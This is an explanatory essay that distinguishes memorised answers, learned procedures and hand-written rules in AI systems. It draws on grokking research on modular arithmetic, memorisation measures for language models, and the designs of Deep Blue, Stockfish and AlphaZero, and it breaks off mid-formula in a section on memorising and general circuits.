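# Telling memorised answers, learned procedures and hand-written rules apart when judging what an AI system can do

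## What separates a memorised answer, a learned procedure and a hand-written rule?

An AI system can produce a correct answer in three ways. It may have memorised that answer, or a near copy of it, during training. It may have learned a general procedure during training, one that gives correct answers for a whole class of inputs, including inputs that were not in its training data. Or it may have followed hand-written rules that people programmed. The difference matters for evaluation because a test has a limited number of questions, and the system will later have to answer others.

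In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Some sceptics think language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word (a "token"), work in much the same way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that evidence from inside these models no longer supports such a simple view, though they accept that plain memorisation is part of what the models do.

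### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 shows the problem well. It is ordinary addition on a loop of the numbers 0 to 112. After 112 the count starts again at 0, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full loop of 113, so the answer is 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

A lookup table can do the task by listing 12,769 inputs with their answers, but it gives no answer for any other input. A programmer can also write a line of code that does the task, `(a + b) % 113`, in a few seconds.

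The remaining way is to train a neural network. A network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training gradually changes those numbers until the outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of the pairs, roughly 3,800, and kept the other 8,900 or so for a held-out test, which is a test on examples kept out of the training data. Accuracy on the held-out pairs eventually rose to near 100%, although nobody had given the network instructions for adding.

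Suppose the network also gets the last few pairs right. The table, the code and the network then give the same answers on all 12,769 possible inputs, so no test score can separate them. Millière and Buckner (2024) make the same point more generally in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, where they argue that the match between inputs and outputs is insufficient evidence about the mechanism connecting them.

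A table of answers and a rule agree on every question only if the table is complete. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of addition modulo 5 with three training examples: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A table of those three answers and a rule for addition both get every training example right. For 2 + 4, however, the rule gives 1, while the table has no entry. Held-out tests are useful because they include questions that a table built from the training data could not answer.

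The three systems also differ when the task is extended to numbers above 112. Given 200 + 300, the line of code correctly returns 48. The full table has no row for 200. The network of Nanda and colleagues cannot accept 200 as an input, because it has only 113 input symbols, one for each number from 0 to 112. Its learned procedure is general across the 12,769 pairs of those numbers, but does not extend beyond them. Calling a procedure "general" therefore tells the reader little unless one also states which inputs it covers.

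### Who produced it, and what form it takes

The three labels mix two questions. "Hand-written" describes origin, which is whether people or training produced the behaviour. "Memorised" describes form, which is whether the system stores answers or carries out a procedure. The grid below crosses the two questions. It is an analytical device and isn't based on an established taxonomy.

| | Stored answers | Procedure |
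|---|---|---|
| **People produced it** | An opening book that chess experts compiled | The search routine in a chess program |
| **Training produced it** | A memorised answer to a test question | A learned circuit for addition modulo 113 |

In the chess examples, a position is the placement of the pieces together with whose turn it is and a few remaining rights, such as the right to castle. A legal move is one that the rules allow in that position. An opening book is a lookup table that lists positions from the early part of the game with a recommended move for each. Search means trying out possible future moves and comparing the positions they lead to, and it works even in positions that nobody has listed. In the remaining cell, a "circuit" is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation.

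Whether an AI system recalls stored answers or works them out matters more for predicting its performance on new inputs than whether it was programmed or trained. A programmed search routine copes with new positions, and a trained network may answer a question only by recalling a stored answer. People tend to confuse the two distinctions. They conclude that a system cannot cope with anything new because it "was only programmed", or that it can because it "learned", but neither conclusion follows from how the system was made.

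Someone can read hand-written code and work out in advance where it will stop working. People have to run experiments to find the limits of a learned procedure, because nobody can read a trained network's parameters in that way.

A mechanism in the grid can have more than one origin. A programmer would fill in the 12,769 table entries by running the one line of code over every pair and saving the results, so a hand-written rule would have generated the stored answers. The cells also describe mechanisms, not whole systems. Chess engines combine mechanisms from several cells, and so do language models, in which Beckmann and Queloz find a "motley mix" of memorised fragments, shallow shortcuts and general circuits, all running in parallel.

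Summary measures of skill don't show this mixture. In chess, the usual measure is the Elo rating, which is computed from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available points against them, and ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. Because the rating depends only on results, two engines with the same Elo may get their moves from quite different cells.

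### Why the form is a matter of degree

The line between stored answers and a procedure is less sharp than the grid makes it look. The table for addition modulo 113, for example, can be shrunk in steps. Because a + b equals b + a, nearly half of the entries are redundant, and 6,441 are enough if we add an instruction to put the smaller number first. Each row of the full table is the row above it shifted by one place, so we could instead keep a single row of 113 entries and an instruction for how far to shift it. That row is just the numbers from 0 to 112 in order, so we can drop it too and count instead, which leaves only a rule. The table holds fewer answers and relies on more instructions after each step, but it doesn't obviously stop being a table at any one of them.

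A heuristic, a rule of thumb that is right for some inputs and wrong for others, also falls in the middle ground. One heuristic for this task is to add the numbers and ignore the 113. It is right for just over half of all pairs, those whose sum is below 113, and wrong for the rest. It would score 100% on a test that used only numbers up to 56.

Trained networks contain heuristics of this sort. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on records of Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. Beckmann and Queloz report that other researchers found narrow decision rules in it, such as one that updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Such a rule is more than a stored answer because it applies to many games, but it covers only a small part of the rules of Othello.

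If form is a matter of degree, it should be possible to measure it, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, propose a way. Their measure uses compression. Take a piece of data x, a trained model M, and a reference model R that stands for general knowledge of the subject. The amount of x that M has memorised is

H(x | R) − H(x | R, M)

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x that one can write with the help of the models named after the bar. In practice they estimate these lengths from the probabilities that the models assign to x, and the result is above zero only where M finds x more likely than R does. Their example is the value of 2 to the power 100, a number of 31 digits. A model that outputs it may look as if it must have stored it, but if the reference model can do the multiplication, the digits add little to the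 count. The measure inherits a weakness from the reference model. If R is poor at arithmetic, some of M's real skill will count as memorisation.

Morris and colleagues also trained networks on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so anything a network retained had to be memorised. GPT-type networks held about 3.6 bits per parameter. In the addition task, each answer is between 0 and 112 and carries about 6.8 bits, so the full table amounts to roughly 87,000 bits and would fit into about 24,000 parameters. The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give for their network imply more than 200,000. This estimate is only a guide because the figure of 3.6 bits comes from different networks and data, but it suggests that their network had ample room to store every answer, so lack of space alone does not explain why it learned a procedure.

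### Memorised wording and memorised answers

Much of the research on memorisation in language models is about text that a model reproduces word for word, which matters for privacy and copyright. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) defines verbatim memorisation as the exact reproduction of training data. The usual test is to give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the original words.

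An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has memorised an exam needs to test for more than verbatim recall. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, in which a model reproduces the content of a training text in different words. It notes that models very often learn facts without memorising any document that contains them. A model may therefore have memorised the answers to an exam even if it cannot recite any of the questions.

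Reciting text does not prove memorisation either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) raises this objection. Some continuations are easy to guess, and a model can also copy text from its prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case of copying, in which a model told to repeat a passage does so equally well whether or not the passage was in its training data. They propose also running every test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen, and claiming memorisation only where the model gives the training text a clearly higher probability.

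The comparison matters for short passages. OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, correctly continued 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from that data for ten tokens. It did so about 24% as often on newer passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall at that length was prediction. Cooper and colleagues' test can detect memorisation but cannot rule it out, because a passage below the threshold may still be in the model's memory in a form that this particular prompt did not bring out.

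Some evidence suggests that guessing and recalling also differ inside the models. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained classifiers on attention weights, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. The division that best fitted these weights was between reproduced passages that the model had guessed through general language ability and those it had recalled because they occurred many times in the training data.

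*ReverseMath* (2026) gives an example of what appears to be a memorised answer. The method rewrites known mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity. One problem's answer changed from 20 to −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, but then wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20. The last expression equals 99, so the model apparently replaced its correct result with the stored answer to the original problem. Models gave the original answer more often on older problem sets, which have had more time to get into training data. This is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it.

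A model can also memorise the method for a type of problem as a fixed series of steps with gaps for the numbers. Such a solution template might subtract whenever someone has some apples and gives away some fruit. It gives the right answer whatever the numbers are, but the wrong one if the person gives away oranges and the question asks about apples. A test that changes only the numbers will therefore not expose it. Solution templates belong in the middle ground with the heuristics.

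### Testing from outside and looking inside

Held-out tests are the standard defence against memorisation, but they work only if the questions were absent from the training data. Millière and Buckner point out that contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in that data, is increasingly hard to avoid when models train on text from the whole internet. They add that the usual checks look for matching strings of text, so they easily miss paraphrased questions.

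A held-out question may also closely resemble the training examples. Nanda and colleagues took their held-out pairs from the same table as the training pairs, and as Zhao notes of such tasks, the model only has to fill in missing entries. An out-of-distribution test is more demanding because it uses inputs of a kind that is absent or very rare in the training data. Researchers trained Othello-GPT without any game that opened with the move C5, which excluded about a quarter of all possible lines of play, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

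Other methods examine the network's internal activity. One uses a probe, a small predictor that researchers train to extract a given piece of information from that activity, such as the contents of one square of a board. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could recover the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

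Ablation, in which researchers switch off part of a network to see what it contributes, gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components they had identified as the addition circuit, accuracy fell to chance, which is strong evidence that the network depended on them. If performance survives an ablation, the result is harder to interpret, because the part may have been irrelevant or another part may have done the same job.

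## Which parts of a chess engine are rules, stored answers and learned judgement?

Chess engines, the programs that choose chess moves, are easier to separate into parts than language models, because their designers have usually published the code or a description of each part. Deep Blue, Stockfish and AlphaZero, which are among the best known, differ in how much of their play comes from hand-written code and how much from training.

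IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. In the paper *Deep Blue*, the machine's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), attribute the win to a chip built for chess search, a system that ran many of these chips in parallel, a search that followed some lines further than others, a database of grandmaster games and a complex evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further.

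### How the search chooses a move

People wrote Deep Blue's search procedure. It is based on minimax, which assumes that each side will choose its best move. Scores are in pawns, and a positive score is good for the engine.

Suppose the engine has to choose between moves A and B and looks one reply ahead. The opponent has two replies to A, which lead to positions with scores of +1 and +3. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the engine, so A is worth +1. The first reply to B that the engine examines leads to a score of −2. B cannot be worth more than −2, because the opponent can always choose that reply. A is worth more, so the engine can reject B without examining B's other replies.

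The same reasoning works at any depth. If e(s) is the evaluation function's score for position s, then the minimax value V(s) is

- e(s), if the search stops at s
- the largest value among the positions one legal move away, if the engine is to move
- the smallest value among those positions, if the opponent is to move.

Programmers call the shortcut with move B alpha-beta pruning. It saves work without changing the result. Even if one of the unexamined replies to B were worth +9 to the engine, the opponent would play the reply worth −2 instead.

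The saving depends on the order in which the engine examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to check all of B's replies and then both of A's. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, leads to 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, final positions. Pruning cuts that number to 2,449 if the moves are perfectly ordered, but saves nothing if they are in the worst order. Chess programs therefore contain many hand-written rules for guessing which moves to try first.

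### Where Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from

Minimax needs no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Most of Deep Blue's knowledge was in its evaluation function, which added up values for about 8,000 features of a position. These ranged from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns involving many pieces. In a much simplified version, an extra pawn might count +1, an exposed enemy king +0.4 and a badly placed bishop −0.3, for a total of +1.1.

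The designers chose the features and set most of the values by hand, but some of the values in this famous example of a programmed system came from data. They did some automatic tuning, and they experimented with adjusting the function so that the program would predict more of the moves grandmasters had played.

The evaluation function was a large collection of heuristics. For example, an exposed king is usually a weakness, but it hardly matters if the opponent has no pieces left to attack it with. Search makes up for some of the errors these heuristics cause. The evaluation function does not need a feature for "the queen is about to be captured" if the search looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

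Deep Blue had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which grandmasters had compiled by hand. When a game left the book, the machine could still use what its designers called the extended book. They had written a program that summarised 700,000 grandmaster games, taking into account how often players had chosen each move in a position, how strong those players were and how the games had ended. Deep Blue used this summary to raise or lower a move's score during the search.

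While the opening book stored moves to play, the extended book stored evidence about moves, which the search could usually override. The extended book doesn't fit neatly into any cell of the grid in the previous section, because people wrote its formula, its content came from data, and nobody trained a network.

Deep Blue's remaining stored knowledge was a set of endgame databases. They covered every position with five or fewer pieces, including kings, and some positions with six. A program had computed them exhaustively, without relying on anyone's judgement.

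### Lookup tables that are never wrong

An endgame database of this kind, now usually called a tablebase, lists every possible position with certain pieces and gives the correct result for each. A program builds it backwards from the end of the game:

1. It lists all the positions with the chosen pieces and marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
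3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no more positions change. The positions left over are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program builds the smaller tables first and looks up the results there.

A tablebase plays its endings better than any grandmaster, although people often criticise a system that "only looks up the answer". It has an answer for every position in those endings, just as the full table for addition modulo 113 has an answer for every sum. An opening book covers only a tiny share of the positions that can arise, and its moves are only as good as the judgement of the people who chose them.

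A tablebase is correct only for the rules its builders gave it. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A tablebase that ignores this rule can list a position as won even though the opponent could claim a draw first.

The other limit is the size of the table. A king and queen against a king can be placed in at most 64 × 63 × 62 ways, which gives about 500,000 positions once we count whose turn it is. With five pieces, the same calculation gives about 1.8 billion positions for each combination of pieces. Every further piece multiplies the number by nearly 60, so nobody can build a table for the 32 pieces at the start of a game.

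An engine can use a tablebase before the game reaches a position that the table covers. If a line of the search ends in such a position, the engine can replace the evaluation function's estimate with the exact result. A player who sees only the engine's move cannot tell whether an estimate or an exact result decided it.

### How Stockfish's evaluation changed

Stockfish is a free, open-source engine that began with a hand-written evaluation function like Deep Blue's. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe version 8, a release from the period when Stockfish was the champion program. Its score for a position s was a weighted sum,

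v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

where each φ measures a feature, such as king safety or trapped pieces, and each w is the weight of that feature. The developers chose the features, and they arrived at the weights through a mixture of manual and automatic tuning.

Many of the rules in its search were heuristics too. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, null-move pruning can change the result of the search. It assumes that passing would be worse than making the best available move. If the engine's position would still be excellent after passing, the program treats the line as good and stops examining it. The assumption fails in some endings, where every legal move makes the player's position worse, so the developers added more heuristics to recognise these positions.

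As it plays, the engine also fills a lookup table called the transposition table. This holds results for positions the search has already examined, in case a different order of moves leads to the same position. These stored answers come from the engine's own search a few seconds or minutes earlier, not from people or training.

Developers had tried neural networks as evaluation functions before, but Silver and colleagues noted in 2017 that such programs had been unable to compete with faster, hand-written ones. An alpha-beta search needs a score for millions of positions per second, and most networks are too slow for that. Programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, solved this problem with a type of network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". According to the Chessprogramming wiki (2023), Hisayori Noda introduced it to Stockfish in 2019. A chess move changes only one or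 two pieces, so the program can keep most of its calculation from the previous position and update the rest.

The change to neural evaluation took more than three years:

- In August 2020 the developers added the network to Stockfish's main code and kept the hand-written evaluation beside it, as the Stockfish blog announced.
- In September 2020 they released Stockfish 12, which was much stronger than version 11.
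- In July 2021 they released Stockfish 14, whose network had trained on billions of positions from the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method.
- In February 2024 they released Stockfish 16.1, which no longer had a hand-written evaluation.

Sources disagree about when Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was removed. The Chessprogramming wiki places the removal in Stockfish 16, from June 2023. Stockfish's release notes list it among the changes in version 16.1, and a copy of those notes, *Stockfish 16.1* (2024), gives the month. The release notes are the better authority because they are the project's own record. Some research papers still describe recent versions of Stockfish as having a hand-written evaluation, which is wrong for any version from 16.1 onwards.

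Current versions of Stockfish therefore combine a search that people wrote with an evaluation learned in training. People still decide what information the network receives. For Stockfish 18, the developers added a set of inputs about threats. In the release notes, they report that the whole release gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17.

In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) tried to separate the effect of better programs from that of faster computers. Crafty, an engine from 1996, had a rating of about 2000 when he ran it on a desktop processor of that time with one second per move. The same program reached 2614 on a modern computer. On the old processor, it reached 2718 after he added modern search methods and a neural evaluation.

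By this count, programming contributed about 720 rating points and hardware about 615. The margins of error are as large as 97 points, so the two contributions may be nearly equal. The 720 points include both hand-written and learned improvements. Still, two quite different changes to the same engine raised its rating by similar amounts.

### What AlphaZero learned and what people gave it

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing both sides of its training games (self-play), without human games or hand-written chess features. Its network takes a position and gives each move a probability, which ranks the moves. It also estimates the final result, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

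People programmed the rules of the game and the search, a version of Monte Carlo tree search that explores promising moves more deeply than others and averages the network's estimates. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax passes the largest error in any line up to the top of the search.

Training began with random parameters, so the first games were close to random play. It then repeated these steps:

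1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network prefers, that have led to good estimates and that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
2. The program chooses a move, with a higher chance for moves that received more simulations.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
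4. Training adjusts the network to reduce a measure of error, (z − v)² − Σ π log p. Here p is the probability that the network gave to a move, π is the share of the simulations that the move received, and the sum runs over all moves. A small further term discourages very large parameters.

Suppose the network estimated a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The first part of the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it shrinks if the network raises its estimate. Suppose the network also gave a move a probability of 10%, but the move received 40% of the simulations. Reducing the second part of the error raises the 10% towards 40%. The network thus learns to predict the outcome of the search, and the next search starts from better predictions.

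In chess, this process took nine hours and 44 million games. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the network.

Silver and colleagues then played the trained system, AlphaZero, against Stockfish 8 in 100 games. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72, scoring 64%. In a longer match from 2018, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, as Chess.com reported in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. That is a score of 57%, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero was clearly the stronger player, but "crushes" overstates the margin.

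These matches compared complete systems on different hardware. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won despite examining far fewer positions, which suggests that its network was much better at picking out the moves worth examining. The results don't show how either engine would have performed with the other's search.

The results also provide little evidence about how the network arrives at its judgements. Silver and colleagues started further matches from the 12 most common human openings, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from each of them. These matches were a limited test of breadth because AlphaZero had often played all 12 openings in training. Later in those games it must have met many positions that were new to it, so recall of whole positions is unlikely to explain its strength. Its network could still have relied on a great many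 heuristics, or on some internal form of look-ahead. Researchers have since searched for such look-ahead in Leela's network.

### Moving each method to another game

AlphaZero generalised the method of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier system that learned by self-play to play Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. To do so, the researchers allowed for draws and removed a trick that relied on the symmetry of the Go board. They used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, except that they scaled the amount of random variation in the search to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

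People still had to program each game's rules and design a format for the network's inputs and outputs. For example, the chess network chooses among 4,672 possible moves and the shogi network among 11,259, although only a few of these are legal in any one position. Everything else came from a new training run. The shogi system played 24 million games against itself and then beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws. The Go system beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

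For Deep Blue, a change of game would have meant replacing most of the machine.

| What the new game needs | Deep Blue's design | AlphaZero's method |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | A new chip, because the move generator was part of the hardware | A new rules program and new input and output formats |
| Search | The same principle, with new rules about which lines to extend | The same search |
| Evaluation | New features and values from experts | A new training run |
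| Openings | A new book and a new collection of games | Nothing |
| Endings | New tables, if the game allows them | Nothing |

The chess chip alone had taken more than three years to complete. The usual endgame tables would also not have worked for shogi. Small tables are possible in chess because captures leave fewer pieces on the board. In shogi, a captured piece changes sides and can return to the board, so the number of pieces in the game never falls.

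Go would have been harder still. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* gives about 250 possible moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess. Without pruning, looking four moves ahead in Go means examining about 3.9 billion positions, some 2,600 times as many as in chess. According to DeepMind, Go programs had reached only amateur level after decades of work.

Hand-written methods can also move between games. Elmo, one of a group of shogi programs that had recently beaten human champions, used a search much like Stockfish's. The programmers of these shogi programs had transferred the general design from chess by writing new shogi knowledge. NNUE later went in the opposite direction, from shogi to chess. Transferring Deep Blue's design to another game mainly took years of expert work, while transferring AlphaZero's method mainly took computing power.

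Deep Blue's victory showed that a fast search with hand-written chess knowledge could beat the best human player in a match. Its designers built it only to play chess, and the win gave no evidence that it could do anything else. AlphaZero's results support the broader claim that one training method can produce very strong players of three different games.

That claim is about the method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Each trained AlphaZero was as limited to its own game as Deep Blue was to chess, even though it had learned its judgement from experience.

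In all three games, two players take turns, both can see the whole board, and the rules determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won. A computer can therefore play millions of practice games and score each one without error. Medical diagnosis and stock trading have no equally exact simulator, so success at three board games is weak evidence that the same method would work in those fields.

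## How does a network move from memorising examples to a general rule?

Early in training, a network learning addition modulo 113 gets its training examples right but does badly on held-out pairs, much as a lookup table would. It can develop a general procedure later in training. Researchers have studied this change in unusual detail because the task is small enough for them to check every possible input.

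### The late jump in test scores

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of operations on two numbers. Each network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It received every number as a separate symbol, so it could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations.

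Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where a ÷ b is the number c for which b × c leaves the remainder a when divided by 97. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which is 1 more than 97. They trained the network on half of the table and held out the other half. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters). Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to get close to perfect. They named this late jump "grokking".

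An evaluator who tested the network after 10,000 steps would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples. That would have been a fair description of its performance at the time, but a poor prediction of how it would perform after more training.

The length of the delay depends on the amount of training data. In one task, with about 25–30% of the table as training data, each further 1% cut in that data raised the typical training time by 40–50%. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together, with little delay. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when they trained on 95% of the table. A short formula generates that whole table, so a network may fail to learn a rule even when the rule is simple.

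### How the learned procedure adds two numbers

Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes after it has grokked. Their main network was a one-layer transformer trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs after about 10,000 epochs.

The network represents numbers as angles. At a frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, so adding 1 to the number turns the angle by k/113 of a full circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A sum above 112 needs no special treatment, because angles repeat after a full circle.

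This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With w = 2πk/113, it carries out these steps for each of them:

1. It converts the inputs to cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these values using two identities from school trigonometry:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

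It then adds up the results for the five frequencies, so the score of a candidate is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

and the answer is the candidate with the highest score.

Take a = 100 and b = 50. Ordinary addition gives 150, which is 37 more than 113, so the right answer is 37. At frequency 14, the angle for 100 is 140.2 degrees and the angle for 50 is 70.1 degrees. They add up to 210.3 degrees, which is also the angle for 37. When c is 37, a + b − c is 113, so at every frequency the angle in the formula is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1. The table compares 37 with three wrong candidates, assuming that all five frequencies count equally, although their weights differ somewhat in the real network.

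| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Frequency 14 alone would hardly separate the right answer, 37, from 45, whose cosine at that frequency is 0.998, but the other frequencies separate them. The strongest wrong candidates are 53 and 21, with about half the score of the right answer. The neighbouring number 38 scores much lower, so if a disturbance caused this network to make an error, it would be more likely to answer 53 than to miss by one.

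The first step is itself a small lookup table, with one row for each of the 113 numbers. The network stores facts about single numbers and computes the answer from them, whereas a memorised table would store an answer for every pair.

### How ablation separated the two circuits

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network respond almost entirely to one frequency each. A good fit could still be misleading, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the formula by ablation. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, as mentioned in the first section. When they instead removed everything except those frequencies, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70%, which means the rest of the output was slightly harmful by the end of training.

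They then ran both ablations on copies of the network saved earlier in training. If an early copy still answers its training examples without the five frequencies, it must be answering them in some other way, presumably from memory. This gave them a picture of three phases:

- During memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, the network learned its training examples, and removing the five frequencies made little difference.
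- During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the training answers. Performance with only those frequencies began to improve, but the full network's held-out loss stayed flat.
- During clean-up, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the overall size of the parameters dropped sharply and the held-out loss suddenly fell.

The sudden jump therefore came after some 8,000 epochs of gradual change that did not show up in the training or test scores. During that time, the memorising components were still active and contributed wrong scores on unseen pairs. These apparently outweighed the new circuit's scores until the clean-up removed those components.

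Nobody could have used these measurements to predict the jump, because they require knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

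### Why training favours the rule

The network probably had room to store every answer, so something else must have led it to change to a procedure. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that the network changes because training penalises large weights, and the procedure can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs.

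Their account depends on weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter a little at each step unless the examples push it back up. With weight decay, training reduces the sum

error + (α/2) × P²

where P is the overall size of the parameters and α is the strength of the weight decay. When a network already gets every training example right, it can still reduce its error by giving the right answers higher scores, which makes it more confident. Higher scores need larger parameters, however, and the other term penalises those.

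Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small parameters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a memorising circuit needs a parameter size of P = 30 to reach a certain score on the training examples, and a general circuit needs P = 20 to reach the same score. The penalty on parameter size, αP²/2, is then 450α for the memorising circuit and 200α for the general one. Both circuits answer every training example correctly, but training can lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

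The memorising circuit needs larger weights with every added example, because it has to store something new each time. The general circuit already gives the right answer for a new example, so the weights it needs stay the same size. Memorising therefore takes smaller weights than the general rule when there are few examples, but larger ones once the number of examples passes a critical data size, at which the two circuits need equally large weights.

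This explains which circuit the network ends up relying on. Explaining the delay requires a further assumption, that the general circuit takes longer to learn. In a simplified simulation by Varma and colleagues, held-out performance never improved when the general circuit was the less efficient of the two. When both circuits developed at the same speed, held-out performance improved without a delay.

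They tested four predictions on addition modulo 113:

- Memorising should cost more as the data grows. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough real data to produce an almost pure general circuit. The memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same score when they had more examples, and the general ones did not.
- A network should lose the rule if it trains further on too few examples. They took networks that had learned from the complete table and continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed to nearly zero. They called this "ungrokking".
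- The strength of the weight decay should not affect where the collapse happens, because it scales the cost of both circuits alike. The results for different strengths were almost identical.
- Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and a middling test score. Out of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six did so, including one that reached 83%.

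Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory, because Varma and colleagues knew of no earlier report of it and predicted where it should occur. They only removed training examples, so new material cannot have overwritten what the network had learned. Accuracy on the remaining examples stayed at 100%, so the loss of the general procedure did not show in the training score. The mixed networks are weaker support, because the theory allowed for them but did not require them, and they appeared in only six of 200 runs. Varma and colleagues also suspect that many of them would have reached a perfect score with longer training.

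Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. Power and colleagues' division network grokked without any weight decay, and Varma and colleagues suggest that the training method may itself favour efficient circuits, though more weakly. They also call the critical size an oversimplification. A network that started from random parameters needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues also do not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn.

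### Memorising and general circuits in the same network

When a network answers a training example correctly, the answer could come from either circuit. Researchers tell the two apart by putting wrong answers into the training data. If the training data lists 62 as the answer to 7 + 8, a network that follows the rule will answer 15, and one that answers 62 must have memorised it.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97. They replaced 35% of the training answers, about 1,650, with random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorised nearly all of the wrong answers and still learned the rule, getting close to 100% on the held-out pairs.

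They could also tell which neurons did which job. The trigonometric procedure needs neurons whose connections rise and fall in a regular wave, while memorising neurons have no such pattern. For a set of connections with strength fⱼ at each frequency j, the measure

Σ fⱼ⁴ / (Σ fⱼ²)²

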